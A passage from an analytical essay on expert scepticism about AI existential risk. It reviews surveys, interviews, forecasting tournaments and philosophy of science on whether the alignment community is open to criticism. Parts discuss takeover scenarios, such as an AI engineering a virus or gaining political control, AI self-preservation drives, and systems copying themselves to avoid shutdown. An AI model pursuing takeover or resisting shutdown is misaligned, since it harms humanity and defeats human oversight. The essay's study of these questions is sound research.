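Self-selection also makes it hard to learn what people at AI companies think. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI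 and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented among them. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but not how common the worry is among the thousands of engineers who said nothing.

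Hubinger made a much stronger claim than the researchers in Grace's survey, though his figure sounds close to their median. He meant the death of everyone within ten years, while they also counted permanent disempowerment, with no time limit.

### Doubts about timing

We can't tell from a low estimate which step of the argument a researcher rejects. In 2016 Oren Etzioni took the distant dates in his survey as a sign that experts saw no threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied by pointing to an earlier survey, co-written by Nick Bostrom, in which many respondents saw a substantial chance of a bad outcome.

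Each side could cite a survey because Etzioni had asked when superhuman systems would arrive, not whether they would be dangerous. An expert who doubts only that they will arrive soon hasn't rejected any of the later steps in Grace's outline. Her doubt is a reason to think the problem less urgent, and it would count against a confident prediction of disaster within a decade.

Such doubts remain common. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4 per cent of respondents thought that reaching human-level general intelligence would take a fundamental breakthrough. This is a disagreement about technology, so it is weak evidence about whether the alignment community reasoned well about what such systems would do.

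### Doubts about takeover

Some sceptics do reject the later steps. Yann LeCun's remark about destructive emotions may have expressed doubt that AI systems would seek power at all. Grace's survey suggests that researchers are only moderately worried about this part of the argument. When asked about various scenarios over the next thirty years, 46 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about very powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

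Other sceptics doubt that a hostile system could do what the argument requires. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, disputes that AI could design a virus to wipe out humanity. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares the task to building with Lego without instructions. He says the sequence, the temperature and the order of assembly all have to be right, and one misplaced part can ruin the result. He argues that if designing such a virus were easy, drug design would be easy too.

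Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system could trick a person into making the virus, and Nate Soares suggests that it might use an automated laboratory. Both explain who would do the work, but Xing's main objection is that the work would probably fail. Larsen and Soares could add that a far more capable designer would fail less often, but then they would have to explain why intelligence could replace so much trial and error.

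Xing is speaking about his own subjects, so his doubt deserves more weight than a general remark about science fiction. But it applies to only one route to extinction. A system that gained control through money and political influence wouldn't need a virus, and the survey's "disempowerment" could happen without anyone dying. If he is right, people who relied heavily on the virus scenario made a mistake about biology. Whether they also reasoned carelessly depends on whether they consulted biologists and how they responded to what they heard.

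### Doubts about priorities

Many more experts seem to doubt that extinction should rank first among the dangers of AI. In Grace's fourth survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, and 77 per cent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70 per cent were that concerned about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools, authoritarian control of populations and growing inequality. Takeover by a badly aligned AI came well below all of these.

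An even more striking figure comes from O'Donovan and colleagues, who surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked an open question about their main concern. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. People sometimes set this figure against Grace's as though one of them had to be wrong. But Grace asked how likely a disaster is, and O'Donovan asked what worries people most. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and, without a list of options in front of her, first think of the false videos she saw that morning. (The response rate in O'Donovan's survey was 4 per cent, so it is at least as open to the complaint about missing sceptics, or missing worriers.)

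An MIT panel study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is also easy to misread. It asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds, revising their answers after reading one another's reasons. They judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

That sounds far more alarming than anything in Grace's surveys, but IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses would therefore count. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent. The study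 shows that experts from many fields take large harms from AI seriously, but it gives no estimate for extinction.

Someone who accepts the AI risk argument can still reasonably rank these concerns in this order. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. A researcher might work on that first because she thinks it more likely, or because she knows what to do about it. She would be criticising the alignment community's priorities, and perhaps its failure to compare dangers fairly, but she could still agree that its main danger is real. In Grace's survey, 72 per cent of respondents wanted more research on AI safety.

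### Doubts about giving a number

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to giving such figures at all. She argues that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof, and that claims that can't be tested this way resemble religious arguments. Of the doubts described here, hers is the most direct criticism of the alignment community's reasoning. It would apply to Hubinger's figure even if AI later killed everyone, because her complaint is that he has no sound way to arrive at it.

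Grace agrees that the forecasts aren't very reliable and should serve only as rough estimates. But she says governments can't avoid guessing, since any decision about whether to regulate AI already depends on a view of how dangerous it is. She would rather hear the guesses of many well-informed people than rely on the unspoken guess of whoever makes the decision. This is a good reason to collect estimates, but it doesn't meet Khlaaf's demand for testable claims.

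If Khlaaf is right that nobody can justify an estimate of 10 per cent, the same applies to 0.1 per cent, so an expert who refuses to give a figure shouldn't count as having said zero. Surveys are a bad way to find such experts, because nearly everyone asked for a figure gives one. In 2023, an average of 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it. Some of them may have given a number despite sharing Khlaaf's view.

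### How much scepticism is left

Soares told Scripps News that the death of everyone on the planet is "the most likely outcome". Outside experts widely reject that view. In Grace's fourth survey, about three quarters of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 25 per cent. But most of the safety leaders at the summit seem to disagree with him too, since their median estimate was 25 per cent on a question that covered more than extinction. If this scepticism is a sign of bad reasoning in the alignment community, it counts mainly against the community's most confident members.

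Scepticism about the weaker claim, that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, is much less common. About half of the researchers in Grace's survey gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. Some of the others gave 5 per cent, which doesn't dismiss the risk, and the published figures don't show how many think the danger is close to zero. The engineer in 1a3orn's comment, who sees no reason to engage with the arguments for a high p(doom), may be one of those, or she may think the chance is about 5 per cent and carry on with her work anyway.

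## Whether sceptics have engaged, and whether engagement changes minds

Defenders of the AI risk argument often claim that outside experts would worry more if they knew it better. Researchers have tested this claim by asking experts what they know, and by having people read or discuss the argument for periods ranging from five minutes to several months.

### Who knows the terms

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked on AI safety.

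Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One safety term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to protect itself. Russell's reply about the off-switch relies on this idea. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. The abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had "heard of" it, which understates the experts' familiarity with it. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem.

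Knowing a term is a poor measure of knowing an argument, though. In the same survey, 43 per cent had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, though many of them presumably do this in their work. And 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many respondents accepted something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the alignment community's term for it.

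Field also asked people to react to nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn AIs off and that catastrophic risks are overstated, and to want human-level AI sooner. People in the other cluster tended to believe that AIs would have self-preservation drives and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

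The clusters are tendencies rather than two separate camps. Of all respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. So at least a fifth agreed with both statements, which are compatible.

Respondents who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 per cent thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

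### Reading and worrying

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. His correlations can't show this, because worry about AI risk also leads people to read the research.

Suppose 100 researchers each read one introductory essay about AI risk, and it convinces 30 of them. Of those 30, 20 go on to learn the field's vocabulary, but only 7 of the other 70 do. A survey would then find that 74 per cent of those who know the vocabulary are worried, compared with 14 per cent of those who don't, even though nothing they read after the first essay changed anyone's mind.

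Safety researchers also strengthen the link between familiarity and worry, because they learn the terms at work and many chose the work because they were worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that we can always turn AIs off was 1.29, compared with 2.93 for the academics. Only about 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so even eight safety researchers among them would account for much of the gap between that group and the other respondents. Beliefs about timing could also affect both familiarity and worry. The 42 per cent who thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about had little reason to study its dangers.

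The survey included an experiment, which can avoid this problem. Each respondent read an excerpt from one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase could have been due to chance.

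Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and they read for less than five minutes. A study of that size would detect only a large effect. Field thinks the result reflects settled worldviews and perhaps some defensiveness. But some readers may have thought the excerpts were weak. One complained of naive extrapolation from a graph.

### Ninety-seven conversations

Vael Gates gave researchers much longer to think, interviewing 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Gates presented arguments for concern and asked for their responses. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. That makes them a better sample of outside experts than most studies of persuasion have used.

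Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, report that 76 per cent of the researchers had heard of AI safety but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. The researchers were fairly evenly divided on two claims that Gates put to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

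Most of the objections were less crude than the ones Russell collected. Some researchers expected ordinary AI development to solve the problem along the way, or testing to catch it before release. Others thought that designers wouldn't choose such a dangerous objective, or that people and other AI systems would supervise the machine. Others pointed out that people have alignment problems too, or thought that imperfect alignment would be good enough. Seventeen raised misuse as a bigger worry. These replies may be too optimistic, but each addresses a premise of the argument.

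Five or six months later Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again, and 82 replied. According to Shermohammed and Gates, 51 per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent had done something new at work as a result. The effect on beliefs could be in either direction, and people may exaggerate it to please a friendly interviewer. The study also had no comparison group who had a similar conversation with a well-prepared sceptic. Even so, these are large effects for an hour's talk, and they suggest that many researchers in 2022 had no settled view.

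In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for signs of which researchers would change their minds and found few. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments, much as in Field's survey. Those who thought human-level AI would never arrive hardly ever reported changing their minds. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic, which counts against the view that the ablest engineers are the most dismissive. But Gates made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were bound to appear significant by chance.

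Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds during the interview, and 24 (41 per cent) said yes. That figure is too high as an estimate for everyone interviewed, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated.

### What researchers thought of the literature

A sceptic might reply that the result of an interview depends on the interviewer's charm as much as on the argument. Gates and Collin Burns therefore asked roughly 28 machine-learning researchers to go through eight introductions to AI risk, written or recorded as talks, which took around three and a half hours in total. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* ranks the eight by how much the researchers liked, agreed with and learned from them.

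Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ranked first with posts arguing that AI systems can change qualitatively as they grow. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last, just below Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern methods. Both the talk and the essay are favourites in effective altruism. Researchers complained about philosophical approaches and the emphasis on existential risk, and several wanted less speculation and more evidence.

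One commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* observed that Steinhardt's text, which the researchers liked best, makes no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentions alignment. They may have preferred it because it gave them the least to dispute. That can't be the whole explanation, since a talk by Gates that dealt with existential risk throughout came second. But the study measured whether researchers approved of the materials, not whether they changed their minds, so the favourite text may have persuaded nobody of the AI risk argument.

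Everyone also read the texts in the same order and with the writers' names attached, and some of the approval may have been due to a writer's reputation. Still, many of these researchers were unimpressed after spending half an hour on Carlsmith's case and another half hour on Cotra's, so it would be hard to say that they had only heard the conclusion.

Gates and Burns concluded from this result that the field needed more texts by machine-learning researchers for machine-learning researchers. In the discussion that followed, one reader thought this assumed that the arguments were correct and only needed better framing, and wanted them to study why knowledgeable people disagreed. Gates replied that the interviews had covered this. Another reader was alarmed by the suggestion that the community might choose arguments because they persuade. Better presentation would help researchers who have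 misunderstood the case, but it would not satisfy those who understand it and want evidence.

### An evening at Harvard

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 became less sceptical of AI risk. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his and Yudkowsky's book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

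*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and the median response moved from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

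Ten people are too few to establish a trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts could better appreciate Kestin's objections, such as that models trained on human writing may learn human values more easily. The experts may also have heard Soares's arguments before and already adjusted for them. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, after little more than an hour with a practised speaker.

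Before the event, people who knew more about the subject weren't noticeably more worried than people who knew less. This differs from Field's result, but such a self-selected audience is poor evidence of how knowledge relates to worry. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any discipline. Soares also co-wrote the analysis of his own talk, and nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the evening.

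### Months of argument

The most serious attempts to make people engage have come from forecasting researchers. In the summer of 2022, researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts on various dangers, including AI, spent months exchanging forecasts and arguments about threats to humanity with superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments.

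The domain experts and superforecasters didn't converge. According to a summary in the Longterm Wiki, the experts estimated a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and the gap between the two groups was especially large for AI. (A later section covers the accuracy of their short-range forecasts.) But the tournament covered so many topics that it's hard to tell whether a given forecaster engaged seriously with the arguments about AI.

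The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second project, on AI alone, in April and May 2023 and published it in 2024 as *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. For eight weeks the participants read background material, talked online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

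| Median answer or time | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

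The sceptics spent more than twice as many hours on the project as the concerned group but barely changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, so the sceptics had not misunderstood the case for concern. The concerned group's median fell by five points. However, three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4, a development outside the project that had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

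This is strong evidence that ignorance can't explain all scepticism. It is weaker evidence about outside experts, because nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and only two had expertise in a relevant field. Sceptical machine-learning researchers might have raised different objections or conceded different points. People in effective altruism and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the concerned members. The institute wanted people who disagreed strongly, so it left out those with intermediate views, who may be easier to persuade.

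### What they thought they disagreed about

The two groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. Nearly all of them expected extremely capable AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were only ten points apart. The Forecasting Research Institute traces the remaining disagreement about catastrophe largely to four questions:

- how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant area;
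- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The definition of catastrophe also widened the gap. It covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI governed billions of comfortable people for ever wouldn't count, though it would count as permanent disempowerment in Grace's surveys. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent therefore isn't comparable with the 10 per cent median in her latest survey.

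*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The forecasters' four questions are factual and causal under that scheme, and moral differences play little part in their disagreement. Several sceptics considered their own low estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

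The two groups approached the four questions from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when large mammals disappeared after humans reached new continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

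Neither group expected the next few years to settle much of their disagreement. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap to about 21.5 points on average.

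To show how much such a question can matter, the institute describes a sceptic who initially puts the risk at 1 per cent and gives some warning sign a 20 per cent chance of appearing. If the sign appears, her estimate rises to about 3.4 per cent, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 0.4 per cent. The rise would more than triple her estimate but leave it far below that of someone at 25 per cent. The sceptics did say that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them where theory had not, but the other side couldn't supply such demonstrations in eight weeks of discussion.

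Both groups also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks people mostly treat such a change as a sign of new information. That is sensible, but if everyone waits for trusted colleagues to move first, a group can hold its position long after the reasons for it have weakened.

### Three informed sceptics

Informed sceptics reject different premises. One of them, who works in AI, answered *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* point by point in a 2024 LessWrong post, *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*. The researcher completely accepts the central argument that competent systems with the wrong goals could take control, and considers it silly to claim that no AI could ever be an existential threat. The researcher disagrees about timing, and thinks current methods are unlikely to produce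 such a threat in the foreseeable future. The post also argues that a system only needs to be as well aligned as it is powerful, so a badly aligned chatbot that can't act on the world is no threat to humanity.

A commenter asked whether "foreseeable" meant three years or a thousand, and pointed out that AI methods had changed completely in the previous twenty years. This is a good question for anyone whose scepticism depends on the limits of present systems, because such a view can be reasonable one year and out of date the next. The researcher also chose to answer summaries of the ten arguments, not the longer works behind them. A defender of the arguments could fairly ask the researcher to read more, but would still have to say what the summaries left out.

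The superforecasters in the adversarial collaboration accepted that powerful AI was coming but doubted that it would wipe out humanity as soon as the concerned group feared. Some argued that severe harm would require strong physical capabilities as well as thinking. Some expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people even after AI could do most mental work. In terms of Grace's outline, they doubted the fourth step, about how systems gain power, at least on the concerned group's timescale.

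Matthew Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize, whose criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares is discussed above, know the literature well. They disagree with the third step of the argument because they think training on human data gives systems recognisably human drives.

Nielsen, who is worried about AI risk himself, thinks the sceptics' best reply is that people have usually dealt with dangerous technology by allowing innovation and fixing problems as they appear, and that advanced AI would help them do it again. He answers that this works only while the technology improves slowly enough for institutions to adapt. He also rejects the idea that the two sides differ because of money or publicity. He says that sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone, and that many worried people have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI.

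### When neither side moves

In the earlier model of sceptical experts, each engaged person who stays unpersuaded doubles the odds that the alignment community's reasoning is unsound. This model gives a strange result for the adversarial collaboration. If all 11 sceptics count as engaged, independent and unpersuaded, they multiply those odds by 2,048. But the 11 concerned participants also listened to the case against their view and mostly kept it, so by the same arithmetic they multiply the odds that the sceptics reason badly by 2,048.

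Both sides could be reasoning badly, but it is more likely that the model assumed the wrong persuasion rates. The institute picked people who already disagreed strongly, and such people seldom change their minds, whatever they hear. If a sound argument had a 5 per cent chance of persuading one of them and an unsound argument a 3 per cent chance, 11 holdouts would raise the odds that the argument was unsound by a factor of only about 1.3. Their continued disagreement would then be very weak evidence about either side's arguments.

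Averaging the two groups' forecasts hardly helps an observer who would rather not judge between them. The ordinary average of their final medians is about 10 per cent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7 per cent. When two informed groups are this far apart, the choice of averaging method affects the result more than their discussion does.

Gates's interviews suggest that ordinary researchers, who haven't spent weeks defending a forecast, respond differently to engagement. About half of those who replied reported a lasting effect from a single conversation. Unfamiliarity probably explains part of why such researchers are sceptical, and an observer should discount their scepticism accordingly. She can't discount the scepticism of the forecasters who read for 80 hours in the same way, or that of the researchers who sat through Carlsmith's talk and wanted evidence. To know whether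 they are right, she has to examine the premises they reject.

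## When openness to criticism counts as evidence

An observer who can't judge the disputed premises might hope that the alignment community has already tested them. A commenter suggested roughly this in the 2023 LessWrong thread whose first question was *What's the chance that AI doesn't have that much of an impact* this century. 1a3orn had complained that the field would survive criticism of any of its parts. The commenter replied that LessWrong's members are unusually open to criticism and that strong arguments would change their minds, especially arguments about one small part at a time. The commenter questioned whether anyone had made such arguments, and wanted to read them if so.

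This person did not use the point to dismiss the sceptics. The commenter found Yudkowsky and Soares convincing but had still lowered their own p(doom), by perhaps 30 per cent, because intelligent people disagreed. (The commenter also cited LessWrong's record on Covid, which a later section examines.)

A second commenter thought there was little intelligent disagreement, because most of the clever critics hadn't thought about AI risk in depth and were attacking garbled versions of the case. Someone replied that this was true of Steven Pinker and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, but not of Robin Hanson or the philosopher Will MacAskill, who, as they recalled, put the risk at about 3 per cent. Someone else called Hanson "weird" for calmly accepting a grim future, and thought MacAskill believed in the danger but expected alignment to be easy.

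### The argument from openness

Written out in full, the first commenter's reply becomes an argument with one premise that the commenter left unstated, the second:

1. Members of the alignment community change their minds when they meet a strong objection.
2. If the AI risk argument had a serious flaw, somebody would have found it and explained it to them.
3. So if the argument had a serious flaw, they would have changed their minds by now.
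4. They haven't.
5. So the argument probably has no serious flaw.

The second commenter gave a good reason to doubt premise 2. If most clever critics have attacked a garbled version of the argument, few have looked for flaws in the real one. Defenders of the community often claim both that sceptics haven't engaged with the argument and that it has withstood criticism. But the fewer sceptics have engaged with it, the weaker the evidence that it can withstand criticism.

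Even if the argument from openness succeeds, it supports only the quality of the reasoning, not the truth of the conclusion.

### How a flaw survives

Suppose the AI risk argument does have a flaw. Each critic finds it with probability *p*, and the group accepts the point with probability *u*. A single critic then removes the flaw with probability *pu*, so the chance that it survives *k* independent critics is

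(1 − *pu*)^*k*.

The table uses invented numbers. Its last column gives the probability that the argument is flawed, for an observer who started at 50 per cent and then learned that the argument had survived. The calculation assumes for now that a sound argument always survives.

| Critics and group | *p* | *u* | *k* | Chance a flaw survives | Probability of a flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
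| Ten able critics, receptive group | 0.3 | 0.8 | 10 | 6% | 6% |
| Ten able critics, unreceptive group | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 | 74% | 42% |
| One able critic, receptive group | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 76% | 43% |
| Ten critics who barely know the argument, receptive group | 0.03 | 0.8 | 10 | 78% | 44% |

The observer learns much from an argument's survival only in the first row. The groups in the third and fourth rows are just as receptive to criticism, but almost nobody able to find the flaw has spoken to them.

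The critics also have to be independent. Even critics who never copied one another can all miss a flaw if they share an assumption. Suppose there is an even chance that the flaw lies in an assumption all ten share, in which case none of them can see it, and that otherwise each finds it with probability 0.6. Each critic still has a 0.3 chance of finding it overall, as in the first row, but the flaw now survives 50 per cent of the time instead of 6. Adding ninety more critics with the same assumption would make almost no difference.

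### Longino's four norms

Shared assumptions are the main worry of the philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996). She starts from the fact that data alone don't determine which theory they support. People connect the two through background assumptions, and the same data can support different theories for people who assume different things, as in the dispute over whether chatbots cheat and flatter because of alien drives or human ones. Longino thinks that criticism between people with different points of view is what keeps such assumptions from being merely personal. For that criticism to work, she says, a community has to meet four conditions:

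1. It has publicly recognised venues for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. Its members take up criticism. They must "not merely tolerate dissent", and their beliefs have to change over time in response to it.
3. It has public standards for judging theories, which a critic can appeal to when she explains why her point matters.
4. Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that any agreement comes from discussion and not from power or the exclusion of dissenters.

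Under the fourth norm, a person's authority on a question can depend on their training or past record. According to Rolin (2021), Longino's book *The Fate of Knowledge* calls this norm "tempered equality".

A friendly comment section satisfies only the first norm. Uptake corresponds to *u* in the calculation, while the first and fourth norms affect how many critics are heard and how much they differ from one another. The Alignment Forum's rule that newcomers must earn the trust of existing members fits the fourth norm only if members base that trust on the quality of newcomers' work and not on whether they agree.

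The third norm matters most in the dispute between engineers and forum writers. If an engineer objects that nobody has done the experiments, forum members who think careful abstract argument is good evidence can reject her objection in good faith, because it fails by their standards. On Longino's account, she can still judge the community by the standards it professes, even as an outsider, so a group that claims to value testable predictions has to answer the complaint that it makes few. She can also challenge the standards themselves.

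Even so, a community could follow all four norms and be wrong. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity in Longino's sense amounts to agreement about context-specific standards. Where experiments are easy to run, failed ones will tend to expose a bad standard eventually, but people who reason about a future catastrophe can't count on that correction arriving in time.

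### Hearing critics and trusting them

Members of a group can also listen to critics but learn nothing because they distrust them. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes the two problems in the title, which people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear some relevant voices, often by accident, as when a person gets all her news from friends who share her politics. In an echo chamber, they may hear those voices but have learned to distrust them. Members of an echo chamber must share certain core beliefs, including reasons to trust insiders far more than outsiders.

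Exposure to other views can burst an epistemic bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. In Nguyen's toy example, a cult leader teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group and will make them call it a cult. When an outsider does so, the leader's prediction comes true and his followers trust him more.

Some researchers have argued that echo chambers hardly exist, because people visit news sites from across the political spectrum. Nguyen answers that this is evidence only against bubbles. Similarly, the many critical posts on LessWrong show that its members come across criticism, but not how much they trust the critics.

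The alignment community's usual account of sceptics could work like the cult leader's prediction. If a newcomer is told that experts will dismiss the danger because they haven't read about it, or because their salaries depend on AI, every dismissive expert will seem to confirm what she was told. An engineer who has heard that the field recruits like a religion may likewise take a persuasive argument as further proof of recruiting. But the community's account is sometimes correct, and Nguyen stresses that distrust can be justified. Someone who opposed the Nazis during their rise to power in Germany would have been right to distrust most people around him.

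Members of an echo chamber discredit outsiders just for being outsiders, so a useful test is whether a group's members trust a sceptic more once she has shown that she understands the argument. The person in the thread who separated Hanson from Pinker did this. The one who called Hanson weird was objecting to his attitude towards the future, which has no bearing on whether his forecasts are right. LessWrong also fits Nguyen's definition poorly in one respect, since 1a3orn criticised the field's reasoning on the site and other users debated the criticism at length.

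### Broad and specific criticism

A group's openness to criticism may also depend on the target. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* (2022), noticed that his colleagues happily agreed that their profession was systemically racist, but took offence if he asked why they prescribed esketamine for treatment-resistant depression instead of ordinary ketamine. He thought they took offence because the question implied that the psychiatrist he was asking might be failing her patients, whereas the charge of racism accused nobody in particular.

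Alexander saw the same pattern in effective altruism, one of the alignment community's parent movements. A careful post by one of its leaders might get 25 to 50 votes on the movement's forum, while an attack on basing development aid on randomised trials got 389. Somebody had even offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism. Yet the post that seemed to him to upset readers was a detailed argument that a major funder had kept paying for criminal justice reform long after the programme was visibly doing worse than its other programmes. Readers thanked the critic, then disputed the post's arithmetic and tone.

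Zvi Mowshowitz's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* praises effective altruism for paying for public criticism at all, but asks which criticisms the contest's announcement signals it will not reward. In Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, a reader compares the contest to the Catholic Church inviting essays on its sins and having cardinals judge them by the teachings of Jesus. On this view, a group welcomes all criticism except of its fundamentals.

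Alexander replied that he had never meant to call the movement's openness fake. He imagined a new pastor who asks his congregation for criticism, hoping to hear that he sings off-key or speaks too softly, and is told that there is no God. Alexander thought the pastor could fairly decline to discuss this, as long as he had said what kind of criticism he wanted and had at some point thought responsibly about whether God exists.

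A pastor's willingness to hear criticism of his singing is not evidence that God exists. Similarly, if alignment researchers readily correct their experiments and research plans while treating the danger itself as settled, their openness is real, but it does not support the argument for AI risk.

Alexander's observation may also count against the first commenter's claim that LessWrong is especially open to arguments about one small part at a time. Such objections can require a named person to withdraw a particular claim, as Grace's complaint about the shifting meaning of "goal-directed" does, so people may find them the hardest to accept. But Alexander was giving his impressions of two other groups, and the pattern may not hold on LessWrong.

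### What members can tell us about their own openness

A group member who rejects an objection usually does so because she finds it weak. So as far as she can tell, she and her friends have accepted every strong objection they have met, and she would believe this whether or not she was good at judging objections. Members of open and closed groups can both sincerely say that strong arguments would change their minds. Nguyen makes a similar point that people inside an echo chamber can follow good intellectual habits and be led further astray, and are unlikely to discover that they are in one. People who found the group closed may also have left, in which case current members' accounts would leave out their experience.

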